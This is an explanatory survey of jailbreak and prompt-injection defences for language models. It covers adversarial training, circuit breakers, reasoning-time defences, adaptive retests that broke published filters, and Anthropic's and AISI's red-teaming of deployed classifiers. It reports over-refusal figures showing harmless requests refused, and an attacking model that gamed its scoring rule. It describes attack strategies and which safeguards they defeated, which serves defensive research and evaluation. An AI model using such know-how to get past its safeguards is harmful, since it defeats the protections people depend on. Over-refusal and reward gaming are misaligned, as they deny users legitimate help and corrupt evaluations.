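On average, GCG's success rate fell from 54% to 14%, but the win rate fell from 83% to 47%, a loss few companies would accept. Fu and Wang's theory suggests that embeddings work best when the model does not stretch some directions much more than others, so they added a training term that evens out the stretching. This raised Vicuna's win rate from 37% to 65% and made it slightly less robust, but it lowered Llama 3.1's win rate from 46% to 30%. The average win rate rose only to 51%.

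### Perturbing the model's internal activations

A transformer processes a prompt in layers, each of which passes a set of numbers, called activations, to the next. In latent adversarial training, the attack changes these activations partway through the network. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues developed a widely used version in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024). For each harmful request, an algorithm finds a change to the activations that makes a chosen harmful reply likely, and the model then learns to refuse despite that change. Later layers are thought to have more to do with the model's behavior than with the prompt's wording, so one change to their activations might have the same effect as many jailbreaks.

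*Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several latent methods on three models, using seven kinds of attack. Each reply received a score from 0 to 100 for how much it helped with the harmful request. Training in the style of Sheshadri and colleagues reduced the average score from 29 to 10 on Qwen2.5 7B, from 16 to 7 on Llama 3 8B and from 51 to 13 on Mistral 7B. Average accuracy on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by one to four points.

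The improvement was uneven. Against an attack that disguises requests as computer code, the score on Qwen fell only from 23 to 20. Chen and colleagues think this is because the training always targets the same kind of harmful reply. A real jailbreak may get the model to play a role, write code or answer in another language, and the model has not been trained to resist those.

Their own method has no chosen reply. It looks for 512 directions in which to push the activations of an early layer, and measures the average shift that each push causes in a later layer. If *C* is the matrix whose columns are these shifts, *c*₁ to *c*₅₁₂, the algorithm maximises a quantity called the nuclear norm, which satisfies

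$$\|C\|_{*} \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{512}\|c_k\|$$

The two sides are equal only when all the shifts are at right angles. A large nuclear norm therefore requires shifts that are strong and different. Some of the resulting pushes made the model role-play, others made it write code, and others made it simply comply. Training against them reduced the average scores to between 4 and 5, and the score for requests disguised as code to between 6 and 9.

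Training on the 64 most dissimilar pushes worked as well as training on all 512, so variety seems to matter more than number. As in Xhonneux and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning the model to refuse without any attack left it much more vulnerable. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that adding a fixed push to the activations can imitate only fairly simple changes, so a jailbreak that affects the model in a more complicated way may still succeed.

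### Redirecting harmful states

Circuit breakers also act on a model's internal activations, but they are not strictly adversarial training, because no attack takes place during training. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou and colleagues (2024) trained a model on harmful text until its activations no longer resembled the original ones. They also trained it on harmless text to keep its activations there unchanged. Every jailbreak has to bring the model to a state from which it writes something harmful, so if the training removes those states, the form of the jailbreak should not matter.

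Xu and colleagues tested circuit breakers against 13 attacks. On average, the defence reduced attack success by 71% on Mistral 7B and by 77% on Llama 3 8B. On Llama, the success rate of an attack that optimises the prompt fell from 97% to about 10%. The defence was less effective against an attack that approaches its goal over several turns of conversation, which fell from 68% to about 51%, and one that hides the request in a coding task, which fell from 57.5% to 41%. The models lost a little accuracy in mathematics and logic, and took almost no extra time to reply.

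Circuit-breaker training seems to either leave some harmful states intact or miss others. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reports a 100% success rate from attacking the embeddings directly, which requires access to the model's parameters.

### The same attacks on every method

Papers on these methods use different models, requests and judges, so their figures are hard to compare. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on several defences, using 100 harmful requests. The table shows attack success rates on Llama 3 8B. Best-of-N tries many randomly altered copies of a request. Inpainting starts from a harmful reply and uses a second language model to write prompts that might have led to it. The last column shows the share of XSTest's harmless but suspicious-sounding requests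 that the model answered.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| Embedding attacks | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| Latent attacks | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% | 94% | 67% |
| MixAT (GCG and embedding attacks) | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 46% |
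| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

Inpainting succeeded on about nine requests in ten against models trained on embedding or latent attacks, though these models seemed fairly robust when tested only with GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N. Hu and colleagues argue that adversarial training protects a model against prompts close to its training prompts, and that natural-sounding prompts can lie far from all of them. Earlier studies found similar gaps when attackers put a request in the past tense or translated it into a less common language.

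Their solution, distributional adversarial training (DAT), trains the model on a wider range of prompts. For each harmful request in the training set, a language model writes 1,000 different prompts, and the researchers keep the 16 that work best against the model they want to protect. They then add embedding attacks to these prompts. Both parts are necessary. Without the embedding attacks, inpainting attacks succeeded on only 23% of requests, but Best-of-N attacks succeeded on 88%.

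DAT's lead over the other methods comes entirely from the inpainting attack, which the researchers also used to write the training prompts. The test requests came from a different collection, so the model had to generalise to some extent, but not to a new kind of attack. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, which did not use inpainting, DAT did only slightly better than ordinary latent training, with an average score of 6.3 instead of 6.6 on Llama 3 8B. DAT is probably an improvement, but 36% may be too optimistic for an attack that nobody has trained against.

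### Over-refusal and lost capability

The usual capability tests miss much of the damage these methods do. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, embedding training left Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, almost unchanged at 64%, but reduced the share of harmless requests that sound suspicious which the model answered from 66% to 46%. On the larger Qwen2.5 14B, that share fell from 75% to 54% with embedding training, 46% with DAT and 39% with MixAT.

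One reason for the discrepancy is that researchers often give a model exam questions as plain text, without the formatting that marks a user's message in a chat. A model may refuse far more often with that formatting. Xhonneux and colleagues gave their models 5,700 MMLU questions in chat format. The original Zephyr refused none, the R2D2 model refused 308, and the version trained on embedding attacks refused 217.

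Chen and colleagues measured over-refusal with OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The table shows how many each model refused.

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.6% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Latent attacks with a chosen reply | 21.5% | 38.4% | 4.7% |
| DAT | 15.4% | 27.4% | 3.3% |
| Latent attacks without a chosen reply | 12.5% | 19.5% | 4.2% |

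Every method, including the newer, more robust ones, at least doubled the rate of over-refusal on Qwen and nearly doubled it on Llama. Ordinary users would notice a smaller change than these figures suggest, because both tests consist of requests chosen to look dangerous. But some people make such requests as part of their job, such as nurses asking about overdoses or programmers asking about malware.

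Some of the best results come from models trained on the test requests or similar ones. The circuit-breaker model answered 67% of the XSTest requests, slightly more than the original Llama, but its training data included XSTest. Chen and colleagues trained on 1,000 OR-Bench requests that were separate from the test requests but very similar to them. Neither result shows that the model can recognise harmless requests of a different kind.

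The developer can choose a milder setting. Hu and colleagues varied how strongly the training penalised changes to the model's ordinary behaviour. When the penalty was high enough that the model answered almost as many harmless requests as before, DAT was not very robust to inpainting, and did about as well as earlier methods. All these comparisons from 2026 also use open models released in 2024 or earlier, with at most 14 billion parameters. A more capable model might be better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, so the training might make it refuse fewer harmless requests.

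### Whether larger models are more robust

Increasing model size alone has not reliably improved robustness. Mazeika and colleagues compared models of 7 to 70 billion parameters in six families and found no correlation between size and robustness within a family. Differences between families were large, which suggests that training matters more. Xu and colleagues found an average success rate across 13 attacks of 57% against Qwen2.5 7B and 62% against Qwen3 235B, a newer model more than thirty times as large. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures how much computation an attacker needs, also found that larger versions of Qwen2.5, up to 7 billion parameters, were not consistently more robust.

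In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (November 2026), Niloy and Rahaman tested seven open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters with 250 prompts each. Larger models tended to be more robust, but the rank correlation between size and attack success (−0.64) was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). With only seven models, a real and fairly strong relationship could easily miss significance. The models also came from five companies, so differences in training could have hidden an effect of size or created the appearance of one. Mistral 7B gave at least partly harmful replies to 62% of prompts, while two Llama models of 8 billion parameters did so for 17% and 18%.

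The choice of judge also greatly affected the ranking. A simple program that looked for refusal phrases put the success rate against Llama 3.1 8B at 41%, while a language model judge put it at 18%, partly because the program did not recognise refusals written with curly apostrophes. The language model judge is one of the seven models tested, and Niloy and Rahaman have not yet checked it against human labels, so the study is weak evidence either way.

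*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic study of how model size affects robustness. The researchers tested ten Pythia models, with about 8 million to 12 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion. Most of the tasks were yes-or-no questions with checkable answers, such as whether an email is spam or whether a film review is positive. Even tiny models can do these tasks well, and scoring them doesn't require judging whether an output is harmful. Each attack added 10 or 25 tokens to the end of the text. The researchers counted only examples that the model had got right before the attack, so that a weak model's ordinary mistakes were not mistaken for poor robustness.

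Without adversarial training, the effect of model size on robustness depended on the task. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no apparent difference when the task was to say which of two words was longer. Larger Qwen models refused harmful requests more robustly, but the Qwen models had received safety training, and Howe and colleagues suspect that larger models learn more from it.

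### Who gains from more computation

Howe and colleagues then trained the models in rounds of 1,000 examples each, against attacks that kept adapting. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given robustness, but they needed more computation overall because they use more on each example. They were often more robust than small models to kinds of attack they had not trained on.

To see which side gains when both spend more, the researchers calculated how much computation *A* an attacker needs to succeed on 2% of examples after the defender has spent *D* on adversarial training. On a graph where each step along either axis multiplies the amount by ten, the results lie close to a straight line, which means that

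$$A \approx k\,D^{s}$$

Here *s* is the slope of the line and *k* sets its height. For every model size in the study, *s* was below 1, so an attacker could keep the same success rate by increasing their spending by a smaller factor than the defender did. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a defender who spent a hundred times as much would force the attacker to spend only ten times as much. If both sides double their spending, attacks therefore succeed more often.

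Encouragingly, *k* was higher for larger models. If a developer increases both the size of the model and the amount of adversarial training, the compute needed for an attack might rise faster than the compute needed for the defence. Howe and colleagues think that defenders could eventually gain the advantage in this way. However, this is an extrapolation from models far smaller than today's best, and from attacks that made short additions to simple texts, whereas someone attacking a chatbot can rewrite the whole prompt.

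The developer also trains the model only once, while *A* measures the effort needed to attack a single example. This favours the defender if every attack needs a new search, but not if an attacker can find one jailbreak that works on many requests and share it.

### Reasoning for longer

A developer can also have a reasoning model use more computation when it answers, by letting it write out more intermediate steps first. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, researchers at OpenAI varied the amount of reasoning in two of the company's 2024 models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against any of the attacks. Longer reasoning usually improves ordinary answers too, so this defence avoids the usual loss of capability, although replies take longer and cost more.

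Longer reasoning worked well as a defence when the rule was clear. In maths problems containing a passage that the model should ignore, attackers tried to make it answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. They filled the passage with misleading examples, had another language model rewrite it up to 25 times, or optimised the embeddings directly. In many of these tests, the attacks' success rate approached zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened when the model looked up facts on a web page that contained hidden instructions. In a few cases, the success rate rose at first as reasoning increased, perhaps because the model needs some reasoning to understand what the attacker wants.

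Longer reasoning helped much less with requests for harmful information. A second language model that kept rephrasing these requests often found a version that did not clearly break the rules, and more reasoning did not prevent this. For instance, it can be hard to tell whether an answer about plagiarism gives general information or practical help, and human judges disagreed about such cases. An attacker who wanted the information still gets it, even if the model arguably did nothing wrong because the rule was unclear.

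According to the OpenAI researchers, a model can follow a rule under attack only if it can tell instructions apart from the material it is reading, a suitable rule exists, it knows the rule, and it can apply the rule to unfamiliar cases. Longer reasoning helps only with the last of these. Xu and colleagues' tests of o1-mini show a similar division, although they did not vary the reasoning time. An attack that optimises the prompt never succeeded, while one that disguises the request as a different task succeeded 68.5% of the time.

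Attackers can also target the reasoning itself, and the OpenAI team devised an attack that tries to make the model think less. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 also become more robust with longer reasoning, but only if the attacker cannot see the intermediate steps. If the steps are visible, longer reasoning consistently makes the model less robust, probably because a model may work through harmful details before deciding to refuse, and longer reasoning has more room for them. Commercial developers can hide these steps, but anyone who runs an open model can read them.

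Longer reasoning also does not replace adversarial training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that longer reasoning adds the most robustness to models that are already fairly robust, and proposed that it helps more when an attack resembles something in the training data. If so, even light adversarial training would make extra reasoning more useful, but attacks unlike anything in the training data would remain the hardest to stop.

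## Published defences tested again by stronger attackers

Most results for adversarial training in language models come from the people who developed the methods. Developers attack their own defences, but rarely as hard as someone who wants to break them. Several times, other researchers have attacked a batch of published defences, using methods chosen for each one. Most of the defences did far worse than their papers had reported.

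### How image defences fell

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) traces the pattern to early work by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial images. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner then examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness but offered no mathematical guarantee.

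Seven of the defences relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients. They made the gradient useless to an attacker, for instance by altering each picture at random before classifying it. This stalled the attacker's search but did not correct the classifier's mistakes. Once the researchers averaged out the randomness or approximated the missing gradient, six of these defences had an accuracy of 9% or less, and the seventh had 55%. The remaining two defences used adversarial training and did not hide their gradients. Mądry and colleagues' network kept an accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10, while the other network scored 15% against attacks that could change each pixel by only half as much.

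By 2020, developers tested nearly all new defences against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences, each chosen to illustrate a different idea, and reported on all thirteen whatever the outcome. Their attacks broke every defence and reduced most to the accuracy of an undefended network. The attacks used only well-known tools and were simpler than those in the original papers. The developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The developers of twelve defences agreed that the new attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

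Versions of the thirteen defences may still improve robustness, and Tramèr and colleagues do not claim otherwise, but the original tests are no longer evidence that they do.

### Twelve defences for language models

Carlini and Tramèr also took part in the largest study of this kind on language models, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The team attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Three of the defences add instructions to the prompt, three train the model on known attacks, and four are filters. The last two, Data Sentinel and MELON, run a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

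The researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence. Usually this was either a search, in which a language model keeps revising the most promising attempts, or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to write attacks by trial and error. They checked all the successful attacks by hand.

The three defences based on training did badly. MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore injected instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2% against a fixed set of attacks. The search raised this to 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded on every request against circuit breakers. It changed only the text of the prompt, unlike Schwinn's earlier attack on the embeddings. The third defence, StruQ, failed in every case that Nasr and colleagues tested.

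They tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, which simulates prompt injections against an assistant that handles tasks such as email and travel bookings. The table shows results for seven of them, leaving out MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model. The first three columns of figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of fixed attack | Success of search | Success of search, GPT-5 Mini |
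|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching (prompt) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

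The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so anyone who ran only that test would have thought the model perfectly robust. On Gemini, PIGuard resisted the search better than the other defences, but the assistant completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. Spotlighting reduced the search's success against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, so Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that changing the prompt gives no extra robustness seems slightly too strong. Some of that difference may be luck, though, because the search's results vary a good deal from run to run.

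More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes by attacking AgentDojo assistants, some of which had a defence. Together they beat every challenge, though a defence could make each attempt much less likely to work. In one challenge, the MELON defence cut the share of successful submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%.

At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 attempts per scenario. The comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search had a single run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, one did better than the search, with 75%, and two did worse.

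### Why a test gives only an upper bound

Nasr and colleagues draw the lesson that a small, fixed set of attacks is misleading, especially if the developer used similar attacks to build the defence. They also argue that a test can at most fail to show that a defence is broken. The reason is simple to write down. Let *s*(*a*, *i*) be 1 if attack *a* succeeds on task *i* and 0 if it fails. If *T* is the set of attacks that somebody tried and *S* is the set of all attacks the threat model allows, then over *n* tasks

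$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{a\in T}s(a,i)\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{a\in S}s(a,i)$$

The left side is the measured success rate and the right side is the true worst case. Trying another attack can raise the left side but never lower it, so every test gives only an upper bound on robustness.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, describe attacks as giving an upper bound on a model's true robustness and mathematical certificates as giving a lower bound. The gap between the two is wide even for image classifiers. A chatbot whose users can type anything usually has no certificate, so its true robustness could lie anywhere below the figure measured by attacks.

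A failed attack is some evidence that a defence works, and the evidence is stronger if the attack has broken other defences. If a search defeats seven defences and fails against an eighth, the eighth probably has something the others lack. The failure of a search that has never defeated anything means very little. Image researchers can test an attack by removing the limit on how much it may change the pixels. The attack could then replace the whole picture, so if it still fails, it must be faulty. Schwinn and colleagues point out that this check does not carry over to chatbots, because automated attacks often fail against them even with no limit on the prompt.

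### Limits of the retests

Nasr and colleagues broke all twelve defences they tested, but other defences might hold. They chose the twelve for variety and left out designs in which the assistant plans its actions before reading any untrusted text, because the attacks could not have worked in most of the chosen scenarios. Most of the twelve came from academic papers, though Model Armor is a Google product. The success rates come from different tasks and attacks, so they do not show which defence is best.

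The researchers deliberately set no tight limit on the attackers' resources, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. The search also had access to the filters' confidence scores, which a company could keep secret. On AgentDojo, though, successful searches didn't need many attempts. The median was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence.

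A weaker attacker succeeds much less often. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an automated attacker six rounds of revision, no knowledge of which defence was in place, and no feedback except whether an attack had worked. A single injected text also had to work across different user requests. Against PIGuard, this attacker succeeded 28% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the fixed attack had never succeeded. The filter therefore stops most attempts by an attacker with little information and patience, which may be useful, but its perfect score on the fixed test overstated its protection against both the weaker and the stronger attacker.

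Many developers accurately reported how their defence did against the attacks of the day, so it is also a little unfair to treat a retest as exposing an error in the original paper. Readers are mistaken if they take those results as a measure of robustness to attacks in general. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which retests several jailbreak defences with a search tailored to each, presents its results as a harder test, not a correction.

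### The debate over measurement

The upper bound holds only if every success the researchers count is real. In AgentDojo, a program can usually check whether the assistant sent the forbidden email. For jailbreaks, the judge is often another language model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found in a human audit that leading judges did no better than chance, on average, on the kinds of text attacks produce. A defence can look weaker than it is if the judge counts harmless replies as harmful, or stronger if the judge misses harmful ones. Nasr and colleagues saw an attacking model exploit its scoring rule by repeating a phrase many times, which earned high scores without defeating the defence.

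Rando and colleagues describe a case in which a developer filters replies with the same model that later judges them. The defence then always gets a perfect score, because it has already blocked everything the judge would flag. They add that companies update their models without announcement, so researchers can't reliably repeat earlier experiments. Progress was slow even in image research, where everyone could test the same network under the same rules, and they warn that another decade of work on language models may produce little.

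Bugs in testing software also distort results. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing jailbreaks, corrects mistakes in earlier programs, such as wrongly formatted conversations. On some models, these corrections raised attack success by up to 28% with the same requests and attack method. A bug in an attack usually weakens it, so such mistakes tend to make defences look stronger than they are.

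Schwinn and colleagues want researchers to study smaller questions that they can measure properly. They recommend open models, shared leaderboards and a separate score for each kind of harm, because a combined score can mix robustness with a developer's choice of rules. For example, some tests count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, but certain developers never trained their models to refuse this, so no attack is needed. Rando and colleagues also recommend well-defined problems for scientific work, but accept that a demonstration on a vague problem is useful when the danger is clear.

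A well-defined problem may still be the wrong one to study. The pixel limit was well defined, but a decade of work on it produced classifiers that resist small pixel changes and do poorly against fog or coloured polygons. Rando and colleagues mention the argument that the field has become messier because it now deals with real security problems. Prompt injection seems a good compromise, since it is a real threat and a program can often check whether the attack worked.

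### Defences that have held up so far

Some recent defences have done much better against adaptive attacks, and most of these restrict what an assistant can do instead of trying to make the model harder to fool. Ma and colleagues tested four. On GPT-4o-mini, their attacker succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence, but only 7.7% with Progent and 6.4% with DRIFT, which both limit the assistant to actions that the user's request calls for. CaMeL and ROPE, a 2026 design, track where each piece of data came from and also largely resisted the attacks. Ma helped develop ROPE, so its result is not fully independent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), a small preliminary study, reports that an adaptive attack did no better against Progent (2.6% success) than a fixed one (4.2%).

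Progent and ROPE reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completed by at most seven percentage points. DRIFT reduced it by up to 25 points, and CaMeL reduced it the most on four of the five models. These defences get part of their security by limiting what the assistant does when a request is vague. If a user asks the assistant to do everything on an online to-do list, Progent and DRIFT will often let it read the list but not act on it. With filters in place, the assistant did act, and attacks on such open-ended requests succeeded about half the time.

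*RATION* (2026), which controls an assistant's access according to estimated risk, held up less well. Its developers attacked it with a search modelled on that of Nasr and colleagues and succeeded 15.7% of the time. They did not attack the rival defences this way, and they warn that those defences may therefore look stronger than they are.

Ordinary software can provide even stronger checks when the forbidden output is easy to recognise. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model's instructions. The attacker eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself, but no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks when a program checked each reply before the user saw it.

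At least one defence based on training has also done well. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to check before each action whether it serves the user's task. They generated the training attacks with a model rewarded for finding varied strategies. Six kinds of adaptive attack then succeeded on average 2.92% of the time against one model and 3.75% against another, and none reached 10%. The test had only 40 cases, so across the six attacks these averages represent 7 and 9 successes in 240 attempts. The developers also ran the attacks themselves, as did the developers of the thirteen image defences that were broken in 2020.

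How long such results last depends partly on how fast attackers improve. Tramèr and colleagues thought in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents have since devised attack algorithms that outperform more than 30 existing ones, and proposes testing every new defence against this kind of automated attack.

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how much the attacker's ability matters. They had sixteen cooperating AI agents attack each model in 100 scenarios. When the attackers were three weaker Gemini models, Gemini 4 Argon resisted practically every attack within 150 attempts. When Argon was also the attacker, it resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 attempts and in 66% after the full 320.

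The injected instructions were to take harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, and the researchers had switched off Google's defences outside the model, so a real attacker would probably succeed less often. But the same model's measured robustness ranged from nearly perfect to two thirds depending on who attacked it and for how long.

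## Deployed models under attack

The Gemini tests left out Google's defences outside the model, but someone attacking a commercial chatbot usually faces the model's own training, the safeguard classifiers around it, and monitoring that can detect and stop an attack. Tests of all these defences together come closest to real conditions. Most have looked for jailbreaks that get a model to help with weapons or cyberattacks. One model failed after 15 minutes of effort, while more than 1,700 hours of attempts on another system produced no universal jailbreak.

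### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic has published the most detail about its safeguard classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a "constitution", a set of plain-English rules for what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote examples of both allowed and forbidden requests and replies. To vary these examples, the researchers translated them, reworded them and combined them with known jailbreaks. They also had a model invent new attacks.

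They used this material, along with harmless text, to train two classifiers. One reads the user's prompt. The other reads the reply as the model writes it, estimates after each token how likely the whole reply is to be harmful, and stops the reply if that estimate gets too high. The developer can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating new training data.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because making such a weapon takes many steps, and a novice would need reliable help with most of them. None of the 113 submitted reports contained answers to all ten questions,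 even at half the detail an unguarded model gives. At full detail, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and no participant got answers to more than six across all their reports.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built a milder version for chemical weapons and tested it on a prepared set of jailbreak attempts, including some kinds absent from its training data. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time with safety training alone and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and by more on questions about chemistry. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more computation.

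A company could accept those drawbacks, but the paid testers never attacked this version. They spent thousands of hours attacking a different system from the one with the low refusal rate. A prepared set of attacks is also a weak test, as Nasr and colleagues showed by breaking academic filters that had done well on such a set.

The experiment does show that the classifiers added far more protection than the model's own safety training. On a sample of the testers' prompts, a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer about 16% of the time. This figure is low because many testers had reworded the questions into less harmful ones. Safety training reduced the rate to 14%, adding the prompt classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

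One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the attack relied on a mistake in how Anthropic had set up the system, which let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. Testing the classifiers alone would not have revealed the mistake.

### The 2026 version

With more testing, attackers found universal jailbreaks for the original design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 high-risk weaknesses, meaning attacks that got answers to at least six of eight weapons questions with half the detail an unguarded model gives. Four of these attacks got answers to all eight, and they took 27 hours to find on average.

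The classifiers were vulnerable partly because one of them saw only the reply, and some harmful replies look innocent without the prompt. Glukhov and colleagues had identified this weakness in theory, in their argument about coded replies. Attacks that got past the classifiers often made the model less capable. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. This loss varied a lot, so a better attack might avoid most of it.

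The new design evaluates the reply together with the prompt. In its final form, a linear probe first checks every conversation by taking a weighted sum of the guarded model's activations. This adds almost no computation because the model has already produced the activations. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines their scores to decide whether to block. Because the probe uses the model's own activations, it partly avoids the limitation that Ball and colleagues proved for filters much weaker than the model.

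The table compares four versions. The last column sets the computing cost of the original design at 100.

| Design | Attempts by testers | High-risk weaknesses | Per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Prompt and reply judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
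| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version. They found one high-risk weakness, which took 30 hours to discover, and exploiting it did not produce answers to all eight questions.

Testers found too few weaknesses to rank the newer designs. Even if the final version were as easy to break as the original, there would be about a 12% chance of finding at most one weakness in 198,000 attempts. Testers found eight weaknesses in 993,000 attempts on the three newer designs combined, and would have found about 19 at the original rate, so some improvement is likely. But Anthropic changed the questions and the payments between rounds, which also affects how many weaknesses people find.

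The clearest gain is that the final version needs less computation. Cunningham and colleagues also compare its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%. But they also report that the original design, with updated settings, had a rate of only 0.073%, so most of the reduction did not come from the new design.

Their paper also shows that an unclaimed bounty is weak evidence of robustness. None of the bounty testers found a universal jailbreak for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The final version may have universal jailbreaks too.

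### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, works with companies to attack their safeguards. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tried. The answers they obtained were almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

The effort required to break a deployed model has risen sharply in some cases. AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the older one in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The newer one took more than seven hours and required a new method. The comparison covers only two systems, and part of the 40-fold difference arises because a ready-made attack existed for the older one. AISI expects that a novice would need much longer than its experts did.

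A model's protection against one kind of harm is a poor guide to its protection against another. In December 2025, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that AISI needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. Companies build some of their strongest filters for a single subject, and a subject with few innocent uses is easier to block without annoying ordinary users. Protection was uneven even within a subject, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

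Davies also found that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A user who runs such a model can switch off the separate filters and cheaply undo its training to refuse. AISI found that a model's general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Its testers concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much work a company puts into its defences.

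AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on requests for help with cyberattacks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the testers developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. It worked on every malicious request in OpenAI's set, including tasks in which the model acts over several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not check whether the final version worked, because the system it received had a configuration problem.

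For the next model, OpenAI automated much of the search. *GPT-5.6*, the document published with that model, reports more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time spent looking for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to about 80 years on one processor. OpenAI also planned to keep searching after release and to fix what it found.

### The same attacks on four companies' models

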